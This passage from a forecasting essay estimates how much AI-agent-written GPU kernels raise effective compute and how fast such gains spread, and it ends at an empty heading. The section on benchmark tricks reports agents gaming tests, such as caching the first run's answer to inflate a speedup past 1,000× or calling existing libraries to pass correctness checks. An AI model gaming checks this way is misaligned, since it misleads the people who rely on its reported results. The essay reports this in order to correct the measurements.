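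Human help also mattered in the contest. Shui and colleagues had people choose reference code and redirect agents that got stuck. Agents working alone produced kernels that were 1.35 to 13 times slower, and two of those were slower than FlashInfer's. The models were mostly GPT-5 variants and Claude Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for newer models, given how GPT-6 Astra did without hints.

### From one operation to a whole job

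The Baidu results show that very large speedups in some kernels can produce a much smaller overall speedup. The three kernels for DeepSeek's models took 0.332, 0.124 and 0.464 milliseconds in FlashInfer, and 0.011, 0.007 and 0.286 in Baidu's versions. The kernels became 30, 18 and 1.6 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 9.5. But a model that ran each kernel once would go from 0.92 to 0.30 milliseconds, a speedup of 3×, because the kernel that improved least would take 94 percent of the new total. The team timed each kernel on its own set of inputs, so the sum is only an illustration.

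To estimate how much a kernel speedup would help a whole fleet, a forecaster needs to know how the fleet's time is divided among kernels. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded which kernels ran on Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips serving about 20 models. They weighted each application by the chip time it used and kept 30 operations. General attention took 36 percent of the time, and the top five operations took about 64 percent. The GatedDeltaNet update took 3.2 percent, so a 13.7× speedup on it would save 3.0 percent of kernel time. Cutting the time spent on attention by 10 percent would save 3.6 percent.

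Yang and colleagues also asked six agents to write these 30 operations for a non-Nvidia chip, in a programming language that was almost certainly new to them. The best agent, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that reached 10.7 percent of the chip's theoretical limit, weighted by production time. For the typical operation, they ran at 0.85 times the speed of the kernel Alibaba already used. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to parity, at 0.99. The 10.7 percent score covers only the agent's kernels and counts failed operations as zero, so it doesn't show that the fleet has ninefold headroom. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. With a library of optimization notes and detailed timing feedback, agents beat the hand-tuned production kernels on two attention operations.

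*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agent-written kernels both in isolation and in full running models. Five agents rewrote kernels from 11 models on a B200, competing with the kernels that production software already used. In isolation, four of the five agents averaged speedups between 1.6× and 6.6×, depending on the agent and the size of the kernel. The researchers then put the winning kernels back into the full models and ran real requests. Only 22 of 110 attempts worked without changes. After the researchers removed the kernels that caused failures, each agent's set averaged 0.96× to 1.25× the original speed across the models that worked.

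The largest gains came in models where the new kernels took up most of the running time, such as an object detector (up to 2.2×) and the protein-structure model OpenFold3 (1.7×). Language-model serving stayed within 6 percent of its speed with production kernels, which is probably the study's most relevant number for forecasting AI progress.

Amdahl's law explains only part of the shrinkage, because kernels also interfere with each other. When agents also wrote the small kernels inside a layer, 37 percent of their winning layer kernels gave wrong results, and the speedups of those that still worked fell, in one case from 30× to 7×. Claude Code's kernels were at least as fast in isolation as those of KDA, a system that adds planning and review steps to the same Claude model, but they worked in only six of the 11 models, while KDA's worked in all of them.

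### Input shapes, wrong outputs and benchmark tricks

Many kernel speedups hold only for inputs of a certain size. In *CAKE* (2026), a matrix multiplication kernel averaged a 1.27× speedup over four input shapes on a B200 but ran at 0.94× the baseline speed on one of them. Another round of work raised that to 1.02×. A company whose requests mostly had that shape would have lost speed by installing the first version.

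The 1,101× result depends on input size in a similar way. The kernel picks the 2,048 earlier tokens that matter most. In 69 of the 128 test inputs, no text was longer than 2,048 tokens, so the kernel could select everything and skip the scoring. Its speedups over PyTorch ranged from 477× to 5,366× on those inputs and from 107× to 756× on the other 59. Skipping the scoring is a legitimate improvement, but a company that mostly serves long documents would gain much less from the kernel.

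The comparison with experts in *D2K-Bench* may favor the agents for the same reason. Li and colleagues used one expert implementation per task for all input shapes, but in at least one task the agents could write a specialized kernel for each test shape. That could explain some of GPT-6 Astra's 15 percent lead, though the study doesn't measure this effect separately.

A kernel can also be fast because its output is wrong. METR accepted any result within 0.01 of the reference and noted that real users apply stricter tests, including whether training stays stable. Of the failures Yang and colleagues recorded, 38 percent were kernels that ran normally and returned output of the right size but with the wrong numbers. Some kernels in the Oliaro study passed every individual check and still ruined the model that used them. In one case, an image generator produced only texture.

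Agents can also raise the measured speedup without writing a better kernel. Early in their work on the mixture-of-experts layer, Luo and colleagues measured speedups above 1,000×. The test program reused the same input on every repetition, so an agent had stored the answer from the first run and returned it each time. After they banned this caching, the speedup was 93×. In Alibaba's tests, agents often passed by calling an existing library, so Qwen3.7-Max scored 85 percent on correctness while only 44 percent of its running time was in code written in the required language.

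Timing can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) warns that short test runs can rank kernels in the wrong order when a chip is at its power limit. A kernel that is faster in a brief test may draw more power and then be slower over an hour of continuous work.

### When an agent should stop

A theoretical bound for each kernel can catch some of these errors, and it can also tell an agent when more work isn't worthwhile. Engineers call it the kernel's speed of light. It is the roofline model expressed as time:

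$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on a B200. The arithmetic takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or 55 microseconds at a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Reading the two inputs and writing the result moves 100 MB, which takes 13 microseconds at 8 TB per second. The kernel therefore can't finish in less than 55 microseconds. If the current version takes 80, the largest possible speedup is 1.45×, and a claimed 3× speedup must come from an error or a change in the calculation.

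Amdahl's law and the bound together give the most that further optimization could save. If this kernel takes 5 percent of a job's time, a perfect version would save 5 percent × (1 − 55/80), or 1.6 percent of the job's total time. An agent with a limited budget should work first on the kernel with the largest potential saving.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Nvidia on 59 tasks with an H100. When agents using GPT-5-mini wrote low-level code, their kernels averaged only 0.40 times the speed of PyTorch. Having them write in a simpler programming language raised the average to 1.27×, and also telling them how far each kernel was from its bound raised it to 1.56×. A scheduler that stopped work on a kernel once it was near its bound or had stopped improving saved 19 to 43 percent of the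 tokens and kept at least 95 percent of the speedup. The researchers also used the bound to flag impossibly fast kernels, and found that without filtering out cheats, reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

*AutoKernel* uses simpler stopping rules. The system moves to another kernel after five failed changes in a row, two hours of work, a 2× speedup or reaching 90 percent of the chip's peak. The last rule may rarely apply, since Nvidia's H100 tests reached at most 74 percent. A bound based on sustained clock speed would be more useful.

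The bound also fails when an agent changes the algorithm. One *D2K-Bench* task is a step in Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. The standard version multiplies a large rectangular matrix in each of five rounds. The expert version does most of its computation on smaller square matrices and uses the large one only at a few points. Some kernels using this approach beat the theoretical minimum for the standard version, which made the scores meaningless, so Li and colleagues dropped them.

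The Muon kernel is an algorithmic gain, so the ceiling on *u* doesn't apply to it. A forecaster who includes it in *u* should not also count it in software efficiency.

### From kernel speedups to a range for *u*

Alibaba's time shares and the speedups over expert kernels are enough for a rough conversion. With several kernels, Amdahl's law becomes

$$u_{\text{kernels}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

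where *f*ᵢ is each group's share of kernel time and *s*ᵢ its speedup.

| Kernel group | Share of kernel time | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 40.1% | 1.035× | 1.035× | 1.105× |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | 15.1% | 1× | 1.62× | 1.71× |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 8.5% | 1× | 1.23× | 1.43× |
| Everything else | 36.3% | 1× | 1.15× | 1.43× |
| All kernels | 100% | 1.01× | 1.16× | 1.31× |

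The attention figures are the largest gains that Chen and colleagues found over cuDNN and FlashAttention-4. The mixture-of-experts figures come from the contest. The 1.23× figure comes from AlphaEvolve. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.15× without expert explanations and 1.43× with them. Each figure comes from a different chip or set of inputs, and several are best cases, so the middle column is probably somewhat high.

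Kernels also take up only part of a job's time. If that part is 80 percent, the middle case becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.8/1.16), or 1.12. The low case stays at 1.01, and the high case drops to 1.23. Some kernels will fail in production. If failures eliminate half of the time saved, the middle case falls to 1.06, which is about the largest difference Oliaro and colleagues saw in language-model serving.

These numbers are for chips that already run well-tuned software. Smaller organizations often start from something closer to plain PyTorch, and for them METR's 2× is a fair guess. Even with the models of early 2025, METR estimated that having an agent optimize a program would pay for itself after about 27 hours of running on an H100. If such organizations own 20 percent of the world's AI chips and run them at 10 percent of peak, while the other 80 percent run at 25 percent, the well-tuned chips do ten-elevenths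 of the useful work. A twofold gain on the rest adds 0.09 to the fleet's total, giving a *u* of 1.14 in the middle case with failures and 1.30 in the high case. Weighting by number of chips instead of useful work would give 1.25 and 1.39, which overstates the gain because the badly tuned chips do so little of the work.

A reasonable range for *u* from better kernels alone is therefore about 1.0 to 1.3 for the world's fleet, with a best guess near 1.15. For a leading AI company, the upper end is closer to 1.2. Alibaba's time shares come from serving, and AlphaEvolve's 1 percent suggests the gain in frontier training could be near the bottom of the range. The whole range is well below the 1.5 to 2.8× that measured utilization would allow, since much of that potential gain would have to come from communication, scheduling and precision.

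Agents are improving quickly enough that the upper end could rise. GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels ran at 56 percent of expert speed and GPT-6 Astra's at 115 percent. But even if agents made every production kernel 1.5 times as fast, a well-tuned fleet that spends 80 percent of its time in kernels would gain only 1.36×. Ho and colleagues measured effective compute doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a *u* of 1.15 equals about three weeks of progress and a *u* of 1.3 less than six weeks, not counting any effect on later research.

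## Estimating how fast the gain reaches chips already installed

The estimate of 1.15 for *u* assumes that every job in the fleet already runs the better kernels. Companies have to install them first, so a forecaster needs to know how long that takes.

### The argument for a sudden gain

Once an engineer or an agent has written a faster kernel for a chip, a company can install it on every chip of that type within days, because copying code costs almost nothing. Better chips reach the fleet more slowly, since a factory has to make each one and the company has to buy, house and power it.

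Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and buys 100,000 more over a year, each 1.5 times as fast. At the end of the year, its average chip is (1 + 1.5)/2, or 1.25, times as fast. A kernel improvement with a *u* of 1.25 gives the same average as soon as the company has installed it everywhere. GATE also applies software gains to chips already installed and hardware gains only to new ones.

The idea predates today's AI chips. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a common forecast that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg summarized their conference talk in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, but AI had not improved as radically, which suggested to them that new ideas were the bottleneck.

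They then compared two cases. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its developers can afford, and later progress can go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers are stuck, so when they succeed there is enough of it to run many copies at once, and takeoff is sharp. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term similarly, as a large amount of hardware that people can switch to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Salamon (2011) also argued that the transition could be rapid, because software can be copied and enough hardware may already exist to run it faster than a human thinks.

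In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the forum writer hippke used chess as a measurable case. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the modern program Stockfish reaches the same rating on a 486 processor from 1994. By hippke's estimate, modern algorithms were worth two orders of magnitude of compute, or ten years.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* gives a recent version of the argument that software progress on existing hardware could be especially rapid because manufacturing doesn't hold it back. A forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, presents the idea in a simple simulation that treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as three pools of possible progress. The software pool drains fastest once takeoff starts. The post puts the time to build a new supercomputer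 at about 15 months. Its author chose several parameters arbitrarily, so the simulation illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it.

A kernel gain is a much smaller overhang than any of these. Peak throughput limits how much better kernels can gain, but it doesn't limit gains from better algorithms, like the one in chess. Chips at the leading AI companies are also already busy, so the only spare capacity is what running jobs waste. A *u* of 1.15 lets a company run 15 percent more copies of an AI, while hippke's estimate for chess would allow 100 times as many.

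The argument also covers only the time to copy a finished kernel. Writing the kernel may take much longer, just as Stockfish downloads in seconds but took programmers decades to make that good. Installation time is therefore a lower bound on how long a gain takes to arrive.

### Throughput on the same chips over time

MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, gives the cleanest comparisons because companies submit results under common rules about twice a year. Nvidia compared results from its GB300 chips in the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds. On DeepSeek-R1, throughput per chip rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second in the "server" test, where requests arrive over time and the system must meet response-time limits, and from 5,842 to 9,821 in the "offline" test, which has no such limits. Nvidia credits faster kernels, merging several kernels into one, and spreading incoming requests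 more evenly across chips.

In Nvidia's September 2025 results, the new GB300 had only 1.25 times the older GB200's throughput in the server test and 1.45 times offline. Seven months of software work therefore added more than the upgrade to a new chip. The next generation brought a larger gain. According to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the Vera Rubin system reached up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in September 2026, while software had improved results by up to 1.6 times since April. Vendors advertise both kinds of gain, although they measure very different things, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

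Mature workloads improved far less. Lambda, a cloud provider, gained at most 9 percent in six months running Llama 3.1 8B, a small, well-known model, on the same B200 system.

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, and repeats its tests every time the software changes. After DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026, InferenceX tracked how well several chips served it. The largest gain was on AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput per chip rose 110-fold in 26 days, from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second.

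That multiplier has the same baseline problem as speedups over plain PyTorch. The first version ran on slow fallback code and gave each user about two tokens per second, too slow to deploy. The system was usable from 2 May, so SemiAnalysis could then compare throughput at the same speed per user. At 10 tokens per second per user, throughput per chip rose 12.8-fold by 21 May, from 169 to 2,162 tokens per second. Even then, Nvidia's B200 delivered about five times as much at typical user speeds with the same serving program, although the two chips have the same memory bandwidth and AMD's has slightly higher peak compute.

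Gains on Nvidia's chips were smaller because the starting code was better. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a threefold gain on the B300 in less than a week, mostly from one kernel that handles all of a layer's experts at once. On the B200, throughput per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold in six weeks.

PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports a fivefold gain between April and June, but only the later system used speculative decoding, in which a small part of the system predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. The gain was 2.1× when neither system used the technique and 2.6× when both did.

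| Workload | Chip | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server test | GB300 | Sept 2025 to April 2026 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline test | GB300 | Sept 2025 to April 2026 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server test | GB300 | Sept 2025 to April 2026 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline test | GB300 | Sept 2025 to April 2026 | 1.21× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | B200 | Six months to April 2026 | Up to 1.09× |
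| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 10 tokens/s per user | MI355X | 2 to 21 May 2026 | 12.8× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 40 tokens/s per user | GB300 | April to June 2026 | 2.1× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 tokens/s per user | B200 | April to June 2026 | About 1.7× |

These gains are for the whole serving system, including scheduling, memory management and lower precision, so they aren't estimates of *u* for kernels alone. Training may behave differently.

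OpenAI's own account, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026), is the closest thing to evidence from a frontier fleet. It describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that serve the company's users. Together with other kernel work, this cut serving costs by 20 percent. If cost is proportional to chip time, *u* is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on the small model used for speculative decoding, which made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

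A *u* of 1.25 is slightly above 1.2, the upper end that kernel benchmarks suggested for a leading company. OpenAI has a commercial reason to publish its best numbers, and its 20 percent figure seems to include savings from avoiding or precomputing work. But the figure comes from a whole serving system in production, so 1.25 looks achievable for serving.

### Jumps or a run of releases

The gains came mostly through a series of releases, with a few big steps near the start. On the MI355X, engineers made 31 performance changes in under a month, and SemiAnalysis tested a new version every two or three days. Throughput at 10 tokens per second per user was 169 on 2 May, 328 on 4 May, 1,208 on 10 May and 2,162 on 21 May. Shan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since launch to the first update, which fixed many easy problems, and to getting 4-bit weights to work a few days later.

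SemiAnalysis draws the same contrast for the industry in general, with hardware improving in a large step about once a year and software in small releases that can be days apart. OpenAI similarly calls its serving work "a continuous feedback loop" of measuring, changing and checking, and gives no date on which costs fell.

Throughput seems to climb steeply for weeks after a new model or chip appears and then flatten. DeepSeek-R1 and the GB300 were both new to MLPerf in September 2025, and their throughput in the server test then rose by about 16 percent a month. Llama 3.1 8B on the B200 gained about 1.4 percent a month.

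Much of the steep part is a recovery, because utilization can drop when a fleet switches to a new model that lacks well-tuned kernels. If benchmarking starts on launch day, the recovery looks like a gain, even if the fleet ends up no better off than before the switch. Comparing the throughput each model settles at avoids this error.

Faster recovery does raise the average, however. Suppose a model stays in service for a year, starting at half its eventual throughput and improving steadily until tuning ends. If tuning takes six months, the model averages 87.5 percent of its eventual throughput over the year. If agents cut tuning to two months, the average is 95.8 percent, or 1.10 times as much. OpenAI's experience with its own inference chip, Jalapeño, suggests that two months is realistic. The company used AI to bring three models it had not originally planned for to high performance on the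 chip within that time.

### What slows the rollout

Most fleets contain several types of chip, and a kernel tuned for one type may be useless on another. OpenAI says in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that it runs Jalapeño alongside accelerators from other companies. A mixed fleet also makes it harder to know that an improvement is safe everywhere. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) studied Google's fleet of TPUs, the company's own AI chips, and found that an optimization can speed up one workload and slow down another. They write that a single optimization rarely has a significant effect on the whole fleet's efficiency.

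New chips start with the same disadvantage as new models. Wongpanich and colleagues observe that workloads on a new chip may initially run far below its peak performance, then approach it as engineers release software for the chip. So the 1.5× chip in the earlier example would probably not deliver 1.5× on arrival. This narrows the gap between a kernel gain and a hardware gain, which supports the argument.

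Publishing a kernel doesn't put it on other people's chips, either. The MI355X improvements were in a separate development branch of SGLang. As of 22 May 2026, engineers had moved only some of them into the main version, and SemiAnalysis expected users of that version to get about a tenth of the measured throughput.

#### Checking the numbers

A kernel that returns wrong answers can do more harm than a slow one, so companies have to test kernels before installing them. Shan and colleagues describe such a failure in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program. One of its kernels worked only for models whose internal vectors had 4,096 numbers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 7,168. The program originally stopped with an error on the larger size. Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of adding support, and for over a week the program ran normally on default settings but produced corrupted text.

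Numerical errors can also reduce speed. After the SGLang developers fixed a scaling error in one calculation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the full model accepted 70 percent of speculative guesses in one run, up from 57 percent. OpenAI has invested in tools for checking kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol writes, including a program called FpSan. Better tools of this kind would shorten the rollout even if the kernels got no faster.

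#### Training runs already in progress

A developer who wants a new kernel in the middle of a training run usually has to stop the run, restart it from its last saved checkpoint and repeat any work done since then. If this costs *h* hours and the run would otherwise need *R* more hours, the switch saves time when

$$R > \frac{h\,u}{u-1}$$

With an interruption of one hour and a *u* of 1.15, the switch saves time overall if more than about 8 hours of the run remain. With a gain of 1 percent, like the one AlphaEvolve achieved on Gemini's training, more than 101 hours must remain. Both thresholds are short compared with a run that lasts months.

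The larger obstacle is probably the risk that a new kernel makes training unstable, since it can round numbers slightly differently. A developer may not want to take that risk in the middle of an expensive run. Nvidia's engineers switched number formats several times during one pretraining run, so changes of this size are possible, but a cautious developer would wait for the next run. If runs last 100 days and a kernel arrives at a random time, waiting adds 50 days on average.

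#### Rewriting kernels for each model

OpenAI notes that every new family of models still needs new kernels and its own optimizations. An extreme case is TileRT, a serving program that compiles one model's whole text-generation process into a single kernel that never leaves the chip. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that a change in the model's attention mechanism invalidates much of this work. In August 2026, TileRT supported only a few models, and the newest one tested was already a generation old.

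TileRT also shows how quickly companies can put new software on old chips. Xiaomi and the AI company Z.ai both use it to run a fast service on clusters they already had. But TileRT trades total throughput for speed per user. On a server of eight B200s, it reached 340 tokens per second for one user, 1.9 times the previous best, while producing 160 tokens per second per chip. A conventional system on the GB300 produced 240 per chip, at a lower speed per user. Entering the 1.9 as *u* would therefore count a likely loss of throughput as a gain.

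#### Other bottlenecks

A faster kernel may not speed up a job that is limited by something else. Wongpanich and colleagues distinguish jobs limited by the AI chip from those limited by the host, the ordinary computer that prepares data and sends it to the chip. In a host-limited job, a faster kernel only makes the chip wait longer for its next batch. They also found that many of the most expensive jobs at Google were limited by communication between chips. Engineers there improved throughput by up to 1.38× by having chips compute while data was still in transit, a gain that faster arithmetic wouldn't have produced.

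Memory bandwidth also limits the gain, as in the roofline model. For the model in the TileRT test, the limit on eight B200s is about 1,500 tokens per second for one user, without speculative decoding. TileRT reached up to 494 tokens per second on short prompts. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the gap in ordinary serving programs to the delay in starting and synchronizing many small kernels, a problem that gets worse as each kernel gets faster.

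Power is a fairly weak constraint, at least in serving. Data centers reserve a fixed amount of electricity per chip, about 2.17 kilowatts for a B200, and the 1.7× gain on that chip required no more than that. However, a chip that reaches its power limit can lower its clock speed and lose part of the gain.

### A formula for the rollout

These frictions determine the covered share, *s*, which is the fraction of the fleet's useful throughput that comes from jobs running the new kernels. Suppose the whole fleet's throughput was 1 before the change. The covered jobs produced *s* of it and now produce *s* × *u*, while the rest still produce 1 − *s*. Adding these gives

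$$\text{fleet multiplier} = 1 + s\,(u-1)$$

The formula differs from Amdahl's law because separate jobs run side by side, so their throughputs add. With half the fleet covered and a *u* of 2, the fleet multiplier is 1.5, whereas Amdahl's law gives 1.33 for a single job that spent half its time in the kernel before the kernel became twice as fast. The covered share is measured by throughput, not chip count, as in the estimate of *u*.

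Suppose a company has kernels with a *u* of 1.15. In the first week, it installs them for its most popular model on its main type of chip, which covers 20 percent of its throughput. After two months, the kernels cover all serving on that chip, which is 45 percent of throughput. After six months, new training runs use the kernels and engineers have adapted them to a second type of chip, bringing the total to 80 percent. These shares are guesses, though the frictions above make them plausible. The last column shows how much the company's average chip would speed up over the same time from buying 1.5× chips at a rate that doubles the fleet in a year.

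| Time | Covered share | Multiplier from kernels | Multiplier from new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 20% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Two months | 45% | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Six months | 80% | 1.12 | 1.15 |

The gain from kernels is larger for the first few months, but the gain from new chips catches up within half a year. The kernel column applies to the chips the company started with. By the end of the year, new chips would provide 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, of the fleet's throughput. If nobody adapted the kernels to them, the covered share could be at most 40 percent and the fleet multiplier would drop to 1.06. A forecaster should therefore recalculate *s* as the fleet grows.

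### Telling a jump from a ramp

The most useful evidence would be frequent measurements with the model, chip, precision and speed per user held constant. SemiAnalysis' *Historical Trends*, a page of the InferenceX site, plots throughput over time in this way. MLPerf has only two rounds a year, so its results can't distinguish a sudden gain in October from a steady climb between September and April.

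In a jump, one or two releases would account for most of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and throughput would then stay flat, whereas in a ramp each month would add a similar percentage. On the MI355X, about a quarter of the gain on that scale came between 2 and 4 May, half between 4 and 10 May and a quarter between 10 and 21 May, so it was a ramp of under three weeks. Finding out whether mature workloads also improve in steps would require continuing the series for a year on a model that engineers had already tuned.

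Measuring the covered share requires a company's own records of how much throughput ran on each version of its kernels each week, which a benchmark can't provide. Google has part of what is needed. Wongpanich and colleagues track the efficiency of its 150 most costly workloads over time and could isolate the effect of one compiler change, but they omit the fleet's actual figures for proprietary reasons.

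Whether the gain can be treated as a jump also depends on the forecaster's time scale. In GATE, which runs in yearly steps, a gain that takes six months to spread is effectively a jump. In a takeoff that lasts less than a year, the same gain would still be spreading for most of the period.

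## Entering the gain as a jump in level or as part of the growth rate

Even when a gain spreads fast enough for a forecaster to enter it in one step, the forecast depends heavily on which variable the forecaster changes. The difference is clearest in GATE because it has an explicit growth equation for software efficiency, *S*.

The examples below use a *u* of 3. This is far above the best guess of 1.15 for kernels alone, but close to the gain from raising a fleet from 25 to 74 percent of peak, the most that an H100 sustained in Nvidia's tests. The examples assume that people do all the research and spending stays constant, so the extra compute doesn't speed up later research. They also assume that the forecaster has already scaled GATE's hardware figures down from peak to realized throughput.

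### Three ways to enter a threefold gain

#### As a separate factor on physical compute

Effective compute becomes the product of three terms instead of two:

$$C = u \times \tilde{Q} \times S$$

With *u* as its own variable, GATE's equation for the change in effective compute becomes

$$\dot C = C\left(\frac{\dot S}{S} + \frac{\dot u}{u}\right) - \delta_Q\, C + u\, I_q\, H\, S$$

The new term inside the brackets is positive only while the gain is arriving. Once every chip runs the better code, the term drops to zero and effective compute stays three times as high as it would have been. The gain doesn't change *S*, so software growth still starts at 70 percent a year and slows only as it would have without the gain.

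The *u* in the last term means that new chips also run the faster code. Without it, the gain would fade quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. If that continued and 30 percent of the old chips failed each year, a threefold gain confined to the old chips would, after a year, leave the fleet's throughput only about 1.4 times what it would have been without the gain.

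GATE's online version has no setting for *u*, but a user can get the same result by changing three others. AI capability in the model depends on the ratio of compute to requirements, so dividing the requirements by 3 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 3. The training requirement for full automation falls from 10³⁶·⁵ to about 10³⁶·⁰ FLOP, and the minimum runtime requirement falls from 10¹⁵ to about 10¹⁴·⁵ FLOP a year. The user also has to divide the size of the largest existing training run by 3, because faster kernels don't add compute to a run that has already happened. This lowers it from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the range suggested in *GATE*. All the settings are constants, so the gain applies from the first year of the simulation.

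Davidson's model already has a separate variable for one bounded gain, the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, that share rises by about 3× a year until it reaches its cap, and the research equation for software doesn't change.

#### As a jump in software efficiency

Suppose the forecaster triples *S* instead. Effective compute also triples at once, but the higher *S* slows its own growth, an effect that Epoch calls "fishing out". With the technical paper's exponent of 0.32, the growth rate becomes

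$$0.70 \times 3^{-0.32} \times \left(1 - \frac{\log_{10} 3}{4}\right) = 0.70 \times 0.70 \times 0.88 \approx 0.43$$

Growth falls from 70 percent a year to 43 percent. Fishing out alone would lower it to 49 percent, and the ceiling on software accounts for the other 6 points. With the exponent implied by the online documentation, 0.11, growth falls only to 55 percent.

The lead then shrinks. Without the ceiling, the growth equation has an exact solution:

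$$S(t) = \left(S_0^{\,0.32} + 0.224\,t\right)^{3.125}$$

Here *S*₀ is the starting value, *t* is in years, and 0.224 is 0.70 × 0.32. After five years, software efficiency is 10.5 if *S* started at 1 and 18.4 if it started at 3, so the threefold lead has shrunk to 1.8×, or to 1.6× with the ceiling included.

The lead in time, however, stays constant. If *S* starts at 3, it follows the same path as when it starts at 1, but 1.9 years ahead (2.0 with the ceiling). With constant spending, the growth rate depends only on the current level of *S*, so a gain from kernels has the same effect in the model as 1.9 years of algorithm research. That would be right for an algorithmic improvement such as the Muon kernel in *D2K-Bench*, but not for a kernel that does the same arithmetic faster.

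#### As part of the growth trend

A forecaster can also include the gain in the growth rate, often without noticing. Suppose engineers raised utilization from 20 to 60 percent of peak over the past five years. That is a threefold gain, or ln(3)/5 ≈ 22 percent a year. If the forecaster measured software progress by the cost or duration of training, the trend would include this gain, and GATE's rate of 70 percent a year would become 92 percent.

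The 92 percent would accurately describe the past five years. Extrapolating it assumes that utilization keeps tripling every five years, which would take it past 100 percent of peak after about 2.3 years and to 180 percent after five. The correct growth rate from now on is 70 percent plus any further gain in utilization, which can total at most a factor of 1.7.

Real utilization seems to have risen more slowly. In its breakdown of training compute growth, Epoch AI found that utilization rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with estimates (90 percent interval 1.0 to 1.2). That adds about 10 points a year, and at that rate a threefold gain would take more than 11 years. The sample is small and the trend could be zero, but even the top of the interval is below the 1.25× a year in the example.

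A growth term is still the right choice for a gain that will arrive gradually, but it needs an end date to avoid the error. For example, the forecaster can let *u* rise by 22 percent a year for five years and then hold it constant.

The table shows how much each choice raises effective compute above a baseline with no gain. The calculations use the technical paper's exponents and leave out the ceiling on software.

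| Where the forecaster enters the threefold gain | At once | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factor on physical compute | 3× | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| Jump in *S* | 3× | 2.5× | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Past gain left in the software trend | 1× | 1.2× | 1.6× | 1.9× |

The entire effect in the last row is error, because the starting level already includes the gain. This error grows with time, whereas the effect of a jump in *S* fades. A separate factor is the best default for a throughput gain, but entering the gain in *S* is a tolerable approximation for forecasts of a year or two.

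### How much time the gain saves

A permanent multiplier moves every later milestone forward by the time that effective compute would otherwise have taken to grow by the same factor:

$$\text{years saved} = \frac{\log_{10} u}{\text{OOMs of effective compute per year}}$$

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that the effective compute used to develop AI has recently grown by roughly 10× a year, and attributes half of recent progress to more compute and half to better software. At 10× a year, a threefold gain saves just under six months. A fivefold gain, the most that a fleet at 20 percent of peak could achieve, saves a little over eight months.

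The simplest version of Davidson's earlier model assumes growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain shortens its 8-year takeoff by 1.4 years, or about a sixth.

| Growth in effective compute | *u* = 1.15 | *u* = 3 | *u* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 OOMs a year (Davidson, once the share of chips reaches its cap) | 1.8 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 0.5 OOMs a year (Davidson, average) | 1.5 months | 11 months | 17 months |
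| 1 OOM a year (Davidson and Houlden) | 3 weeks | 5.7 months | 8.4 months |
| 1.6 OOMs a year (4.2× from compute, 10× from software) | 2 weeks | 3.5 months | 5.2 months |

The last row combines Epoch AI's measurement of 4.2× yearly growth in the training compute of leading models with its best guess of 10× for software progress. The same kernel gain corresponds to four times as many months in the first row as in the last. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about *u*, unless *u* is close to 1.

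#### Which growth rate to use

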